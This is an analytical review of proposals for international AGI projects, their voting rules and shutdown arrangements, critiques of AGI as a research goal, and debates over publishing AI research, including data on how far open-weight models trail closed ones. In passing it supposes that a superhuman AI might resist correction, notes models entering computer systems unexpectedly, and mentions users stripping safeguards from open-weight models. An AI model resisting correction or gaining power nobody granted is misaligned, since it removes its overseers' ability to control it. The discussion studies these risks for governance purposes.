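MacAskill's January 2026 plan for Forethought has nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan isn't a founder, even though the chipmaker TSMC is based there, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members. He calls the selection unjust to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

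The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at critical moments. MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in exchange for this control.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, whereas the trend in the bridge-power blueprint implies only about $38 billion in 2030. Governments might well share the smaller bill fairly easily, but he doubts that they would put $1 trillion into one project.

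The ban on outside development is looser than MAGIC's. Under the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix, members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and they let the project check that the model won't be able to do much AI research on its own. Below that limit, which is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, they need no permission. Ordinary companies could therefore keep building large models, and the project's monopoly would mainly cover systems that can speed up AI development.

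Several features are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The model weights would be split, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

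MacAskill adds "if technically feasible" to the plan for the weights, which is a reasonable caveat because a model in daily use needs its weights in working form on the machines that run it. Splitting them therefore protects stored copies better than running ones. The switches are also vulnerable, because American forces could try to disconnect them in any data centre on American soil. Still, the arrangement gives the allies more protection than a written promise would. But it shares less than the original Intelsat did. In the online discussion *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one author notes that Intelsat's members received all the technical information, while the AGI project's founding members might get only encrypted pieces.

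Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they didn't train frontier models without permission or attack the members. They would get restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, some of the equity and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. Only members could buy the best chips.

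MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If that weren't enough, the allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or start their own project. He finds the plan most plausible if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they will more likely treat AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet.

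### Who could outvote whom

In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other members in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its basic goals, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

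Suppose countries own all the equity and the United States wants to deploy a new model. The other countries hold 48% between them, so they cannot pass anything the United States opposes. To approve the deployment, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points and the support of six of the nine founders, including itself.

If the eight allies have equal shares, five of them add 9.4 points, for a total of 61.4%. The United States still needs 5.3 more points from the other three allies and the rest of the members. With all eight allies, it reaches 67%, which is just enough. Any four allies can block the decision, however little equity they own.

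On votes alone, this is very close to the 1964 agreement. The United States then needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points held by everyone else, and here it needs 14.7 of 48. Both are a little under a third.

The balance of votes changes when companies buy shares, because companies get no votes. MacAskill doesn't specify whether their shares still count toward the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If they do, the United States still needs another 14.7 percentage points but has fewer countries to ask. If they don't, the American share of the vote rises.

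| Who holds the 23% | American share of votes | Further votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Companies hold half | 58.8% | 7.9 points |
| Companies hold all of it | 67.5% | None |

Shares owned by companies don't count towards the vote, so once companies own 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale to them, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself. It might start with two thirds, since the 23% goes on sale in stages and unsold shares may not count either. The only remaining check on major decisions would be that five other founders have to agree.

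The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes but not the founders' agreement. With the companies' 23%, the United States could choose the laboratory, release the weights, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty without any ally's support. The draft also omits the shutdown switches and the split weights. These omissions are probably oversights, since MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence and expects many of his details to be wrong. It would be easy to restore the founders' condition or copy the 1964 rule, which always required some non-American votes.

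Even with the founders' condition, the allies would have little say over training. MacAskill's examples of major decisions don't include starting a larger training run, although a general policy on scaling up would need two thirds of the votes. If Hausenloy and colleagues are right that a system can become dangerous during training, a veto over deployment might come too late.

### An allied partnership that absorbs its rivals

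Belfield wouldn't expect the allies to have formal votes at all. His US-led partnership of governments and companies is one of four institutions:

- Each country regulates large training runs on its own territory.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, promotes access to AI and checks that countries follow common safeguards.
- A Secure Chips Agreement allows only countries that meet those safeguards to import the most advanced chips.
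- The partnership trains the frontier models.

Belfield mainly compares the project to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States leads that programme, allies contribute different amounts, and those that pay more get more access to the technology. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The project he proposes might be just as expensive. He thinks a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100 equivalents and as much electricity as a city of a million people.

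Belfield expects the American government to consult its partners and then make the decisions itself. The allies could object or withdraw, which gives them some power while the United States still needs their chips, money and researchers, but they would have much less once it had the finished system. Britain and Canada learned this from the Manhattan Project. They contributed research and scientists but, as Belfield recounts, had no part in the decisions, and after the war the United States refused them access to the bomb.

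Belfield ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven properties. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It ranks below a national project on security and below both alternatives on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he acknowledges that researchers don't agree on them. The top mark for resistance to misuse seems generous for a project in which one government makes the final decisions.

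The partnership would grow in stages:

1. Members agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster, train a frontier model and share access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster.
4. They bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership.
5. They negotiate with adversaries and use the partnership as a place to verify any agreement.

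A monopoly would appear only at the fourth stage, and it wouldn't require a law against other projects. Chip makers would give the partnership preference for a set period and might eventually sell their best chips to nobody else. This is politically easier than asking legislatures to shut down an industry at the start, and members can back out if the pilot fails. But for a company that can't buy chips, the effect is much the same as a ban. China would have even more reason to develop its own chip industry. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so the largest outside competitor would remain until the final stage.

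### A global project as a way out of a ban

Scher and colleagues would begin with the ban. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The coalition would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer.

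Supporters of a halt to AGI development don't think a joint project would be enough today, because nobody knows how to make an advanced AI share human values, and an international body would know no more than a company. A monopoly would give researchers more time, but they still wouldn't know when they had solved the problem. The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it may include a long record of successful safety research, agreement among experts, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

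*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of letting one highly secure international project continue during a halt, which would be close to MAGIC. The paper leaves open what would make this exception safe and how several countries could control the project democratically.

Developing superintelligence more slowly doesn't have to mean leaving it to a single builder. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries.

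Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the option of making a global project a condition for lifting a treaty's limits. Finke treats this as a necessary condition in Scher and colleagues' plan, although their wording is looser. Its main attraction is that everyone can see whether the project exists. A single project could also spend more on safety without losing to a competitor. But setting it up wouldn't show that advanced AI had become safe, and its managers would still have to decide when to develop AI further. Finke therefore rates the condition high for ease of verification but only medium for how accurately it tracks the risk.

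A single international project gets low ratings for precedent and for preserving national sovereignty. It might become more powerful than any of the countries that created it, so few governments would be keen to create it. The limits might also stay in force after the danger had passed. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing. Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end such limits. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and none set out specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

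Finke would rather choose the conditions later. The first agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose what countries had to achieve before they relaxed the limits. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

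## The case against making AGI a research goal

The plans for a single project disagree about when AGI development should go ahead, but they all treat AGI as a sensible goal, as do many people who want to delay it. Other critics think the idea of AGI is too vague to guide research, or that it reflects the values of too few people to do so. If they are right, publishing more of the work or adding member states won't fix the problem.

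### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that lead a field to choose poor goals. They find these traps throughout AI research, but think that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

- In the illusion of consensus, people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Journalists and companies repeat claims about AGI as if everyone knew what it was, so the argument about what research should achieve never takes place.
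- "Supercharging bad science" means using vague concepts and badly designed experiments to make claims that nobody can refute. For example, one group of researchers built a model that could connect specific objects with a wider visual context, and called this evidence of "imagination".
- Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical choices. The example here is "universal intelligence", a measure that Legg helped to devise, which scores an agent on how well it achieves goals in many environments. It leaves out whether the goals are any good.
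- In a goal lottery, luck or incentives decide which goals a field adopts. Researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's AI, for decades while the industry put its money into expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.
- Developers run up a generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. The authors list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including handling many tasks and coping with unfamiliar data. A team that promises generality can avoid choosing between them.
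- Normalised exclusion keeps affected communities and experts from other fields out of the choice of goals. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hardly anyone who would have to live with such systems had a say in that.

The paper shows that all six problems exist. It has less evidence that AGI makes them worse, since it argues from examples and doesn't compare AGI research with the rest of the field. The profit definition is the most convincing example, because it differs so much from OpenAI's public definition.

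Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also have doubts about the ARC tests, which include ARC-AGI-3. They expect publicity around the tests to make developers chase high scores that mean little outside them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without an adapter suggests they were right to worry about what such a score measures.

Some critics of AGI as a research goal want researchers to state specific goals, so that others can judge whether a goal is worthwhile and whether anyone has reached it. They also want many goals and approaches, with computing power spread more evenly among them. They want a wider range of people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, the workers who label training data and the people whom AI affects.

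If the field insists on a single overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and on its own it would not meet their first recommendation. They defend it by arguing that people already have good methods for finding out whether a particular technology meets its users' needs.

### Whose idea of intelligence

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), written a year earlier by three of the same authors, examines the values behind AGI. It calls intelligence a "thick concept", meaning that the word, like "healthy", both describes something and judges it. Anyone who defines human-level AI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

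Some of these decisions are easy to miss. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. By contrast, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to measure than mental ones. This in effect ranks mental work above physical work. Most tests also examine one system working alone, whereas people solve many of their biggest problems in groups.

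A project must also decide whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Many AI researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has. A project that accepts this definition will try to build a machine that carries out its designers' wishes very well. If intelligence also includes judging goals, a sufficiently intelligent machine could object to those wishes. The governments in MacAskill's proposal, which would vote on the system's basic goals, presumably want the first kind of machine. Goertzel and Pitt's mature AGI, which can revise its deepest beliefs, is closer to the second.

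Even a definition of AGI meant only as a common language requires choices about its purpose and about which risks count. "Levels of AGI" presents its definition as a way both to measure progress and to assess risks, but the best scale for one purpose may be a poor scale for the other.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object to a few powerful companies and experts choosing the values, not to the presence of values itself. They would rather see these values chosen through elected representatives, citizens' assemblies and other forms of participation, without putting every technical question to a referendum.

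They also warn that transparency won't be enough, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Publishing the assumptions behind an emissions figure does little to help readers who lack the expertise to work out an alternative. This challenges Hibbard's expectation that an open design would reassure people that they had a part in the decisions.

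The argument shows that nobody can define AGI without making value judgements, but that alone doesn't make AGI a bad goal. Health can't be defined without value judgements either, and medicine still makes progress, largely by working on particular diseases. The 2025 paper recommends roughly the same approach for AI.

### Testing a machine with no defined job

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a harsher critique in 2024. They argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it has no defined application, whereas engineers can test a system built for a specific application under the conditions in which people will use it. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures.

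This argument is a persuasive objection to certifying a general system as safe, but it doesn't rule out useful tests. An examiner doesn't need to define AGI to test whether a model will help someone break into a computer. However, a model could pass many such tests and still be dangerous in a use nobody had thought of.

Some people who want to build frontier AI share part of this worry. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Bengio later co-wrote the bridge-power blueprint, so he evidently doesn't think the problem rules out a public frontier project.

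Gebru and Torres also trace the desire to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, through seven related ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They call these the "TESCREAL bundle", after their initials. Transhumanists, for instance, want to use technology to enhance people's abilities and lengthen their lives. Gebru and Torres argue that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

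Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It seems to predict little about what people will do, because it covers both companies that are trying to build AGI and members of Yudkowsky's circle who want to ban superintelligence. LAION and the Centre for Future Generations argue mainly from Europe's dependence on foreign companies, which people can accept as a reason without being transhumanists. A goal can also be good despite having ugly origins. The claims about harm and concentrated power are more important, and researchers can investigate them without using the label.

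### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to AGI for more practical reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that they aren't AI sceptics but expect the big changes to take decades.

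A month after the original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI is a poor target for a large project. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an explosion, and the bomb affected the world at once. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect AGI to have an unmistakable arrival or an immediate effect.

They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with each:

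- Some definitions depend on AI's effects, as OpenAI's does when it refers to economically valuable work. Laws and customs partly determine those effects. If society won't let an AI run large experiments on patients, it can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.
- Others depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. Researchers have trouble observing this.
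- The most common kind uses test scores. They are easy to check, but developers can raise them without making the system more useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people will only be able to identify AGI in retrospect. This would be a problem for MacAskill's draft treaty. A late or disputed ruling on whether AGI had arrived would prolong the temporary arrangements and the American majority, although the 2045 deadline limits the delay.

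They also expect AGI's effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before they benefit much from a new system. Growth averaged less than 3% a year even during the Industrial Revolution. They don't think a country could keep its lead for long either, because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies. In May 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They therefore call a "Manhattan Project for AGI" misguided. They add that its managers couldn't tell when they had finished, and that governments would do better to help people put AI to good use.

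On safety, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which people give it by letting it act in the world. They think people can keep even very capable systems under oversight. This may be too optimistic, because a system that can break into computers may acquire power that nobody meant to give it. Signatories of the White House accord now have to watch for models entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

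Critics have also attacked the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions would be AGI, or very close to it.

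The dispute is mostly about whether AI will start to improve itself rapidly. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in 2025 that they could be wrong about this and called for early-warning systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said their framework applies "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. MacAskill wants a joint project because he thinks the break may be coming. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research its systems now do makes the question more urgent, but it doesn't show that progress has sped up.

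The journalist Derek Thompson admires the original essay but asks what follows if it is wrong about self-improvement. He argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they prefer to strengthen society's defences against misuse, because a ban on spreading dangerous AI relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and they see no physical equivalent for AI. That claim seems too strong while training a frontier model requires chips that very few companies can make, though better algorithms will make controlling chips less effective over time.

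### Whether general intelligence is worth having

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), David Klotz of the Stuttgart Media University questions the assumption that general intelligence is valuable, which most of the other critics do not question. People naturally think it is valuable because it made them the dominant species. Klotz replies that they are judging success by the things that intelligence is good at, and he proposes judging it by how long a form of life survives.

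On this measure, humans have hardly begun, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and horseshoe crabs have been around for 450 million years. In the mass extinctions, small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive, but there is no sign that intelligence did. Klotz also cites a study that found that larger-brained mammals, which have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, face a greater risk of extinction. But large brains do help individual animals. Birds with relatively large brains, for example, have lower death rates.

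Klotz's main argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the danger comes from general problem-solving ability itself, since the knowledge that cures a disease can also help someone create one. Even an AGI that shared human values could therefore change the world in ways it failed to predict.

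The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of many species, most of them extinct, and Klotz compares their whole history with that of a single species. He acknowledges that his examples are all survivors and that artificial intelligence may differ from biological intelligence. He also takes seriously the objection that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but replies that humans have so far created such risks faster than they have learned to control them.

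It is also unclear how much survival over millions of years matters to people who want AGI to cure diseases in the next few decades. Klotz says his evidence undermines their case too, because the claim that AGI would solve humanity's urgent problems is a claim about survival. But a cure would be worth having even if it did not improve humanity's prospects in a hundred million years.

Klotz's ethical conclusions are more useful. He wants developers to be responsible for showing that the risks are manageable, though he doesn't ask for a ban. He thinks that if an AGI might be conscious, its creators would have duties to it like those of parents, including asking whether creating it is in its interest. The main programme proposals largely ignore this sense of "ethical" because they concentrate on what AGI would do to people.

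### Coordination, momentum and rivals

One reply to the critics is that a broad goal helps researchers work together. GoodAI could divide its problem among separate groups only because it had a whole system in mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that agreeing on a goal can sometimes be crucial, as in responding to climate change, but they don't think a research field should assume it needs one. Shared equipment can also help researchers work together. For instance, scientists with very different aims could use LAION's proposed computing centre, even if none of them were pursuing AGI.

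A second reply is that AI is becoming general whatever researchers call it. *AGI is Here* describes the latest models as a "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to count, though they still can't learn continuously or control robots. Companies also have a reason to keep building general models, because they can sell one model to many kinds of customer. This makes Gebru and Torres's advice hard to follow across a whole industry. But the claim that AGI is already here supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because if AGI has arrived and people can still dispute it, reaching it was not a major milestone.

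The third reply is that if careful people give up on AGI, less careful people will decide what it becomes. OpenAI gave a similar reason for becoming a frontier laboratory. *AI is not normal technology* applies this reasoning to countries and argues that the United States and the West must keep control of the technology's direction. The reply has some force if the first group to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, which Kapoor and Narayanan deny. But every laboratory can say the same about its rivals, so the argument gives outsiders no way to tell which one is careful. The critics also don't ask careful researchers to leave AI, since they could still work on safety or on specific systems that people need.

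### A project with a precise definition and democratic control

A public project that published an exact definition of AGI and answered to elected institutions would avoid several of the six traps. Members would know what they had agreed to build, and researchers could say in advance which results would count as failure. Politicians would have to defend the values in the definition openly. The project's goal would depend less on what made money, and its founders' ideology would matter less if voters could replace their aims.

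Whether a collaborative AGI programme avoided the trap of exclusion would depend on who took part. Under MacAskill's plan, governments vote and the United States has a majority. Smitsman and colleagues come closer to what the critics want, with councils that include indigenous and marginalised communities. But the public would still help to govern AGI after others had decided to build it, whereas Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart want people to have a say in whether anyone should pursue it at all.

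A precise definition also might not be testable. MacAskill's is fairly clear, but nobody could check it in a laboratory. The project could instead adopt a fixed list of tasks and test every one. Gebru and Torres would probably find that much safer, but the resulting system might not be general, and Kapoor and Narayanan would expect the developers to get good at the listed tasks without producing much of use in the real world.

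Democratic control wouldn't satisfy the demand for many goals either. A majority could vote to spend $1 trillion on one project and leave little money or computing power for anything else. An exclusive project could also mean forbidding some of the alternatives. Democratic control would hardly change Klotz's objection, because he thinks general intelligence itself is dangerous, regardless of who votes for it.

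## Does publishing AGI research make it safer?

An AGI project has to decide how much of its work to publish. Hibbard and Goertzel wanted open designs so that more people could find the flaws. But in December 2015, days after OpenAI's founders promised to share their research, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* that open designs would let the world's most careless developer determine how fast AGI was developed.

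### The exchange of 2015 and 2016

Alexander imagines a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, so he is willing to test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the top researchers join him and put him far enough ahead to finish his tests. But if he publishes his designs as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on a supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

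This would be a disaster mainly if takeoff is fast and control is hard. Alexander suspects that researchers only need to discover a few basic principles, perhaps enough for an AI as clever as a cow, and can then go the rest of the way by simulating more neurons. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If AI develops in the same way, tests on the cow-level system will reveal little about the superhuman one that soon replaces it. Google can correct its maps after an error causes an accident, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction.

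Alexander also thinks the main benefit of openness, stopping one company from monopolising AI, is too small to justify the risk. If AI advances slowly, the government can break up a company that becomes too powerful. If AI advances too fast for the government to react, giving the research to everyone would be reckless.

Hibbard replied in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The winner of the race to build it would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency was likely to improve explosively. The AI would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time.

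Mammal brains gave him another reason to expect a slow takeoff. Their volumes differ by a factor of 10,000, yet by one measure the number of links separating their neurons stays at about 2.6, because neurons in larger brains have more connections each. If AI works the same way, adding neurons will get harder as the system grows. The analogy is loose, because engineers don't have to connect artificial neurons the way evolution connected real ones.

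Hibbard thought governments could find and stop Dr. Amoral if the public demanded it, because big computers are hard to hide. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. He most feared AI that slips persuasion into ordinary conversations on behalf of paying clients, and a developer working in secret could do this while claiming the best intentions.

Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate even in a slow takeoff, whereas Alexander expected many equally powerful ones. Hibbard reasoned that the first systems would earn money, which their owners would spend on better systems. If so, hardly anyone could run published AGI code, and publishing it would mainly help outsiders supervise the people who could.

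Four days later, in Multiverse According to Ben's *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel conceded that any particular AGI might be safer in the hands of a well-chosen group. But he argued that secrecy also affects what kind of AGI people build. He expected an open project to produce a more robust and beneficial system because it would attract people with varied expertise and have no commercial goal to bias them. A more careful group that wanted to do better could copy the code and develop its own version. He doesn't discuss the possibility that a less careful group could do the same.

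Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about what AGI would look like. If it depended on one simple trick, he saw a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, as long as the people who knew it were trustworthy. If it combined many components that took years to develop, he argued that the secret would leak as employees changed jobs. He wanted people to compare the risk from malicious groups, which openness probably increases, with the risks from well-meaning groups that make mistakes and from companies or armed forces with narrow aims. He didn't claim to have a decisive argument for openness, but he denied that there was one for secrecy.

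### What each argument depends on

| Question | Alexander | Hibbard | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is takeoff? | Possibly very fast | Slow, because hardware and knowledge grow slowly | Probably gradual, after years of work on many components |
| What does a careless developer need? | The published design and a supercomputer | Computing power that few have and governments can detect | Many components and deep expertise |
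| Can a careful developer keep its work secret? | Yes, for long enough to test it | Not easily, because of the resources it uses | Probably not, because staff and spies leak it |
| Whom should the public trust? | Developers who take the danger seriously | Nobody who works in secret | Open communities more than companies or armies |

Takeoff speed matters more to Alexander's argument than the difficulty of control. He says that even if a fast-growing AI stayed obedient, it would be wrong to give everyone the research, because a malicious person could use it to overpower a government. He accepts that openness makes sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy. He says much less about a slow takeoff with hard control, which is closest to the situation in 2026. A careless developer could still do a lot of damage then, but others would have time to notice and respond.

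Hibbard's answer to Dr. Amoral depends on governments as well as hardware, since a visible data centre is a safeguard only if somebody has the authority to shut it down. Even then, his answer only removes an objection to openness. His argument for openness is that outsiders can't verify a secret developer's intentions. This is a good reason to publish a system's purposes and let inspectors examine it, but it doesn't show that everybody should have the code.

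Goertzel's argument depends on openness improving AGI enough to make up for the larger number of people who could misuse it. He suggests using a decision tree to weigh the possibilities but doesn't try to estimate any of them.

### Bostrom on speed, racing and outside help

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) identified three main effects that would follow if developers became somewhat more open about their code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

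Openness may speed up AI development because researchers duplicate less of one another's work. But if a law or social norm required every company to share, some might invest less because their competitors could copy the results. Bostrom therefore thinks a single laboratory that chooses to share will probably speed up progress, while the effect of a general rule is unclear. Faster progress would bring the benefits sooner, which matters to people alive today because almost 1% of them die each year. It would also leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so further openness would mainly speed up other AI research. Bostrom expects the overall effect on speed to be modest.

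He is more worried that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay near the front. Suppose it takes six months to make an AI safe after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead could take that time and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken if it did. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

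A closer race would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for openness. Musk hoped that if many people had powerful AI, nobody could use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom doubts that many AIs would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same open code might all have the same flaw. He also thinks many independent powers would find it harder to agree on limits.

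The third effect, wider engagement, is the best argument for openness. Developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, which they can test all the time, so outside critics are especially useful for safety. Outsiders also have less to gain from a more powerful product, so they may spend more of their effort on safety. However, wider engagement could make an exceptionally careful laboratory's project less safe if less conscientious outsiders joined it.

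### Choosing what to publish

Bostrom's conclusion depends on what a developer shares. Sharing safety methods helps whoever finishes first, including Dr. Amoral, and Bostrom considers it clearly good unless it reveals too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, but it also improves the model as a product.

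If a laboratory announces how powerful its systems are and what it expects to build next, governments and the public can prepare, but its rivals learn how far behind they are and may hurry to catch up. Bostrom is more positive about laboratories publishing their goals and governance arrangements, because competitors have less reason to race if they expect to benefit from each other's success.

Code and scientific results that a laboratory publishes long before AGI will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so the laboratory could be open at first and become secretive later. But if it can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of AGI. OpenAI, for example, has retreated from publishing its research.

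In *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines for sharing each kind of information. She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because a neural network is difficult to reproduce from a paper alone. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start one that might be impossible to shut down. A company could instead publish the code that defines the AGI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check whether the goals were acceptable.

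Krakovna's proposal is harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes largely from training. The developer can publish a description of how the model should behave, but can't point to the lines of code that contain the model's aims. The model's weights are now usually the most valuable thing to publish or withhold, and she doesn't discuss them separately.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

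Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so these figures show no sign that open models are about to overtake closed ones.

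AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first comparison of the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models in July. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in the institute's earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown again.

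A model that lags by only a few months can be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Developers may also train their models to do well on familiar tests, in which case the real gap could be wider than the measured gap.

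A four-month lead is shorter than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. But the leading closed laboratories are even closer to one another than to their open-weight rivals. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are about two points apart, less than the margin of error. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, is four to five points below the lowest of the three. Keeping weights secret has evidently not given any one company a comfortable lead.

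### Misuse and safety research

Open-weight models are easier to misuse because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't withdraw a model after release. They are also cheap to run. AISI warns that this leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of cyber attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Test scores show what a model could do for a criminal, but not how many criminals use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that AI companies' own records show attempts to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Nobody has similar records for a model that runs on a private computer. This makes the misuse of open and closed models difficult to compare, and a lack of reported attacks with open models would be weak evidence that they are safe.

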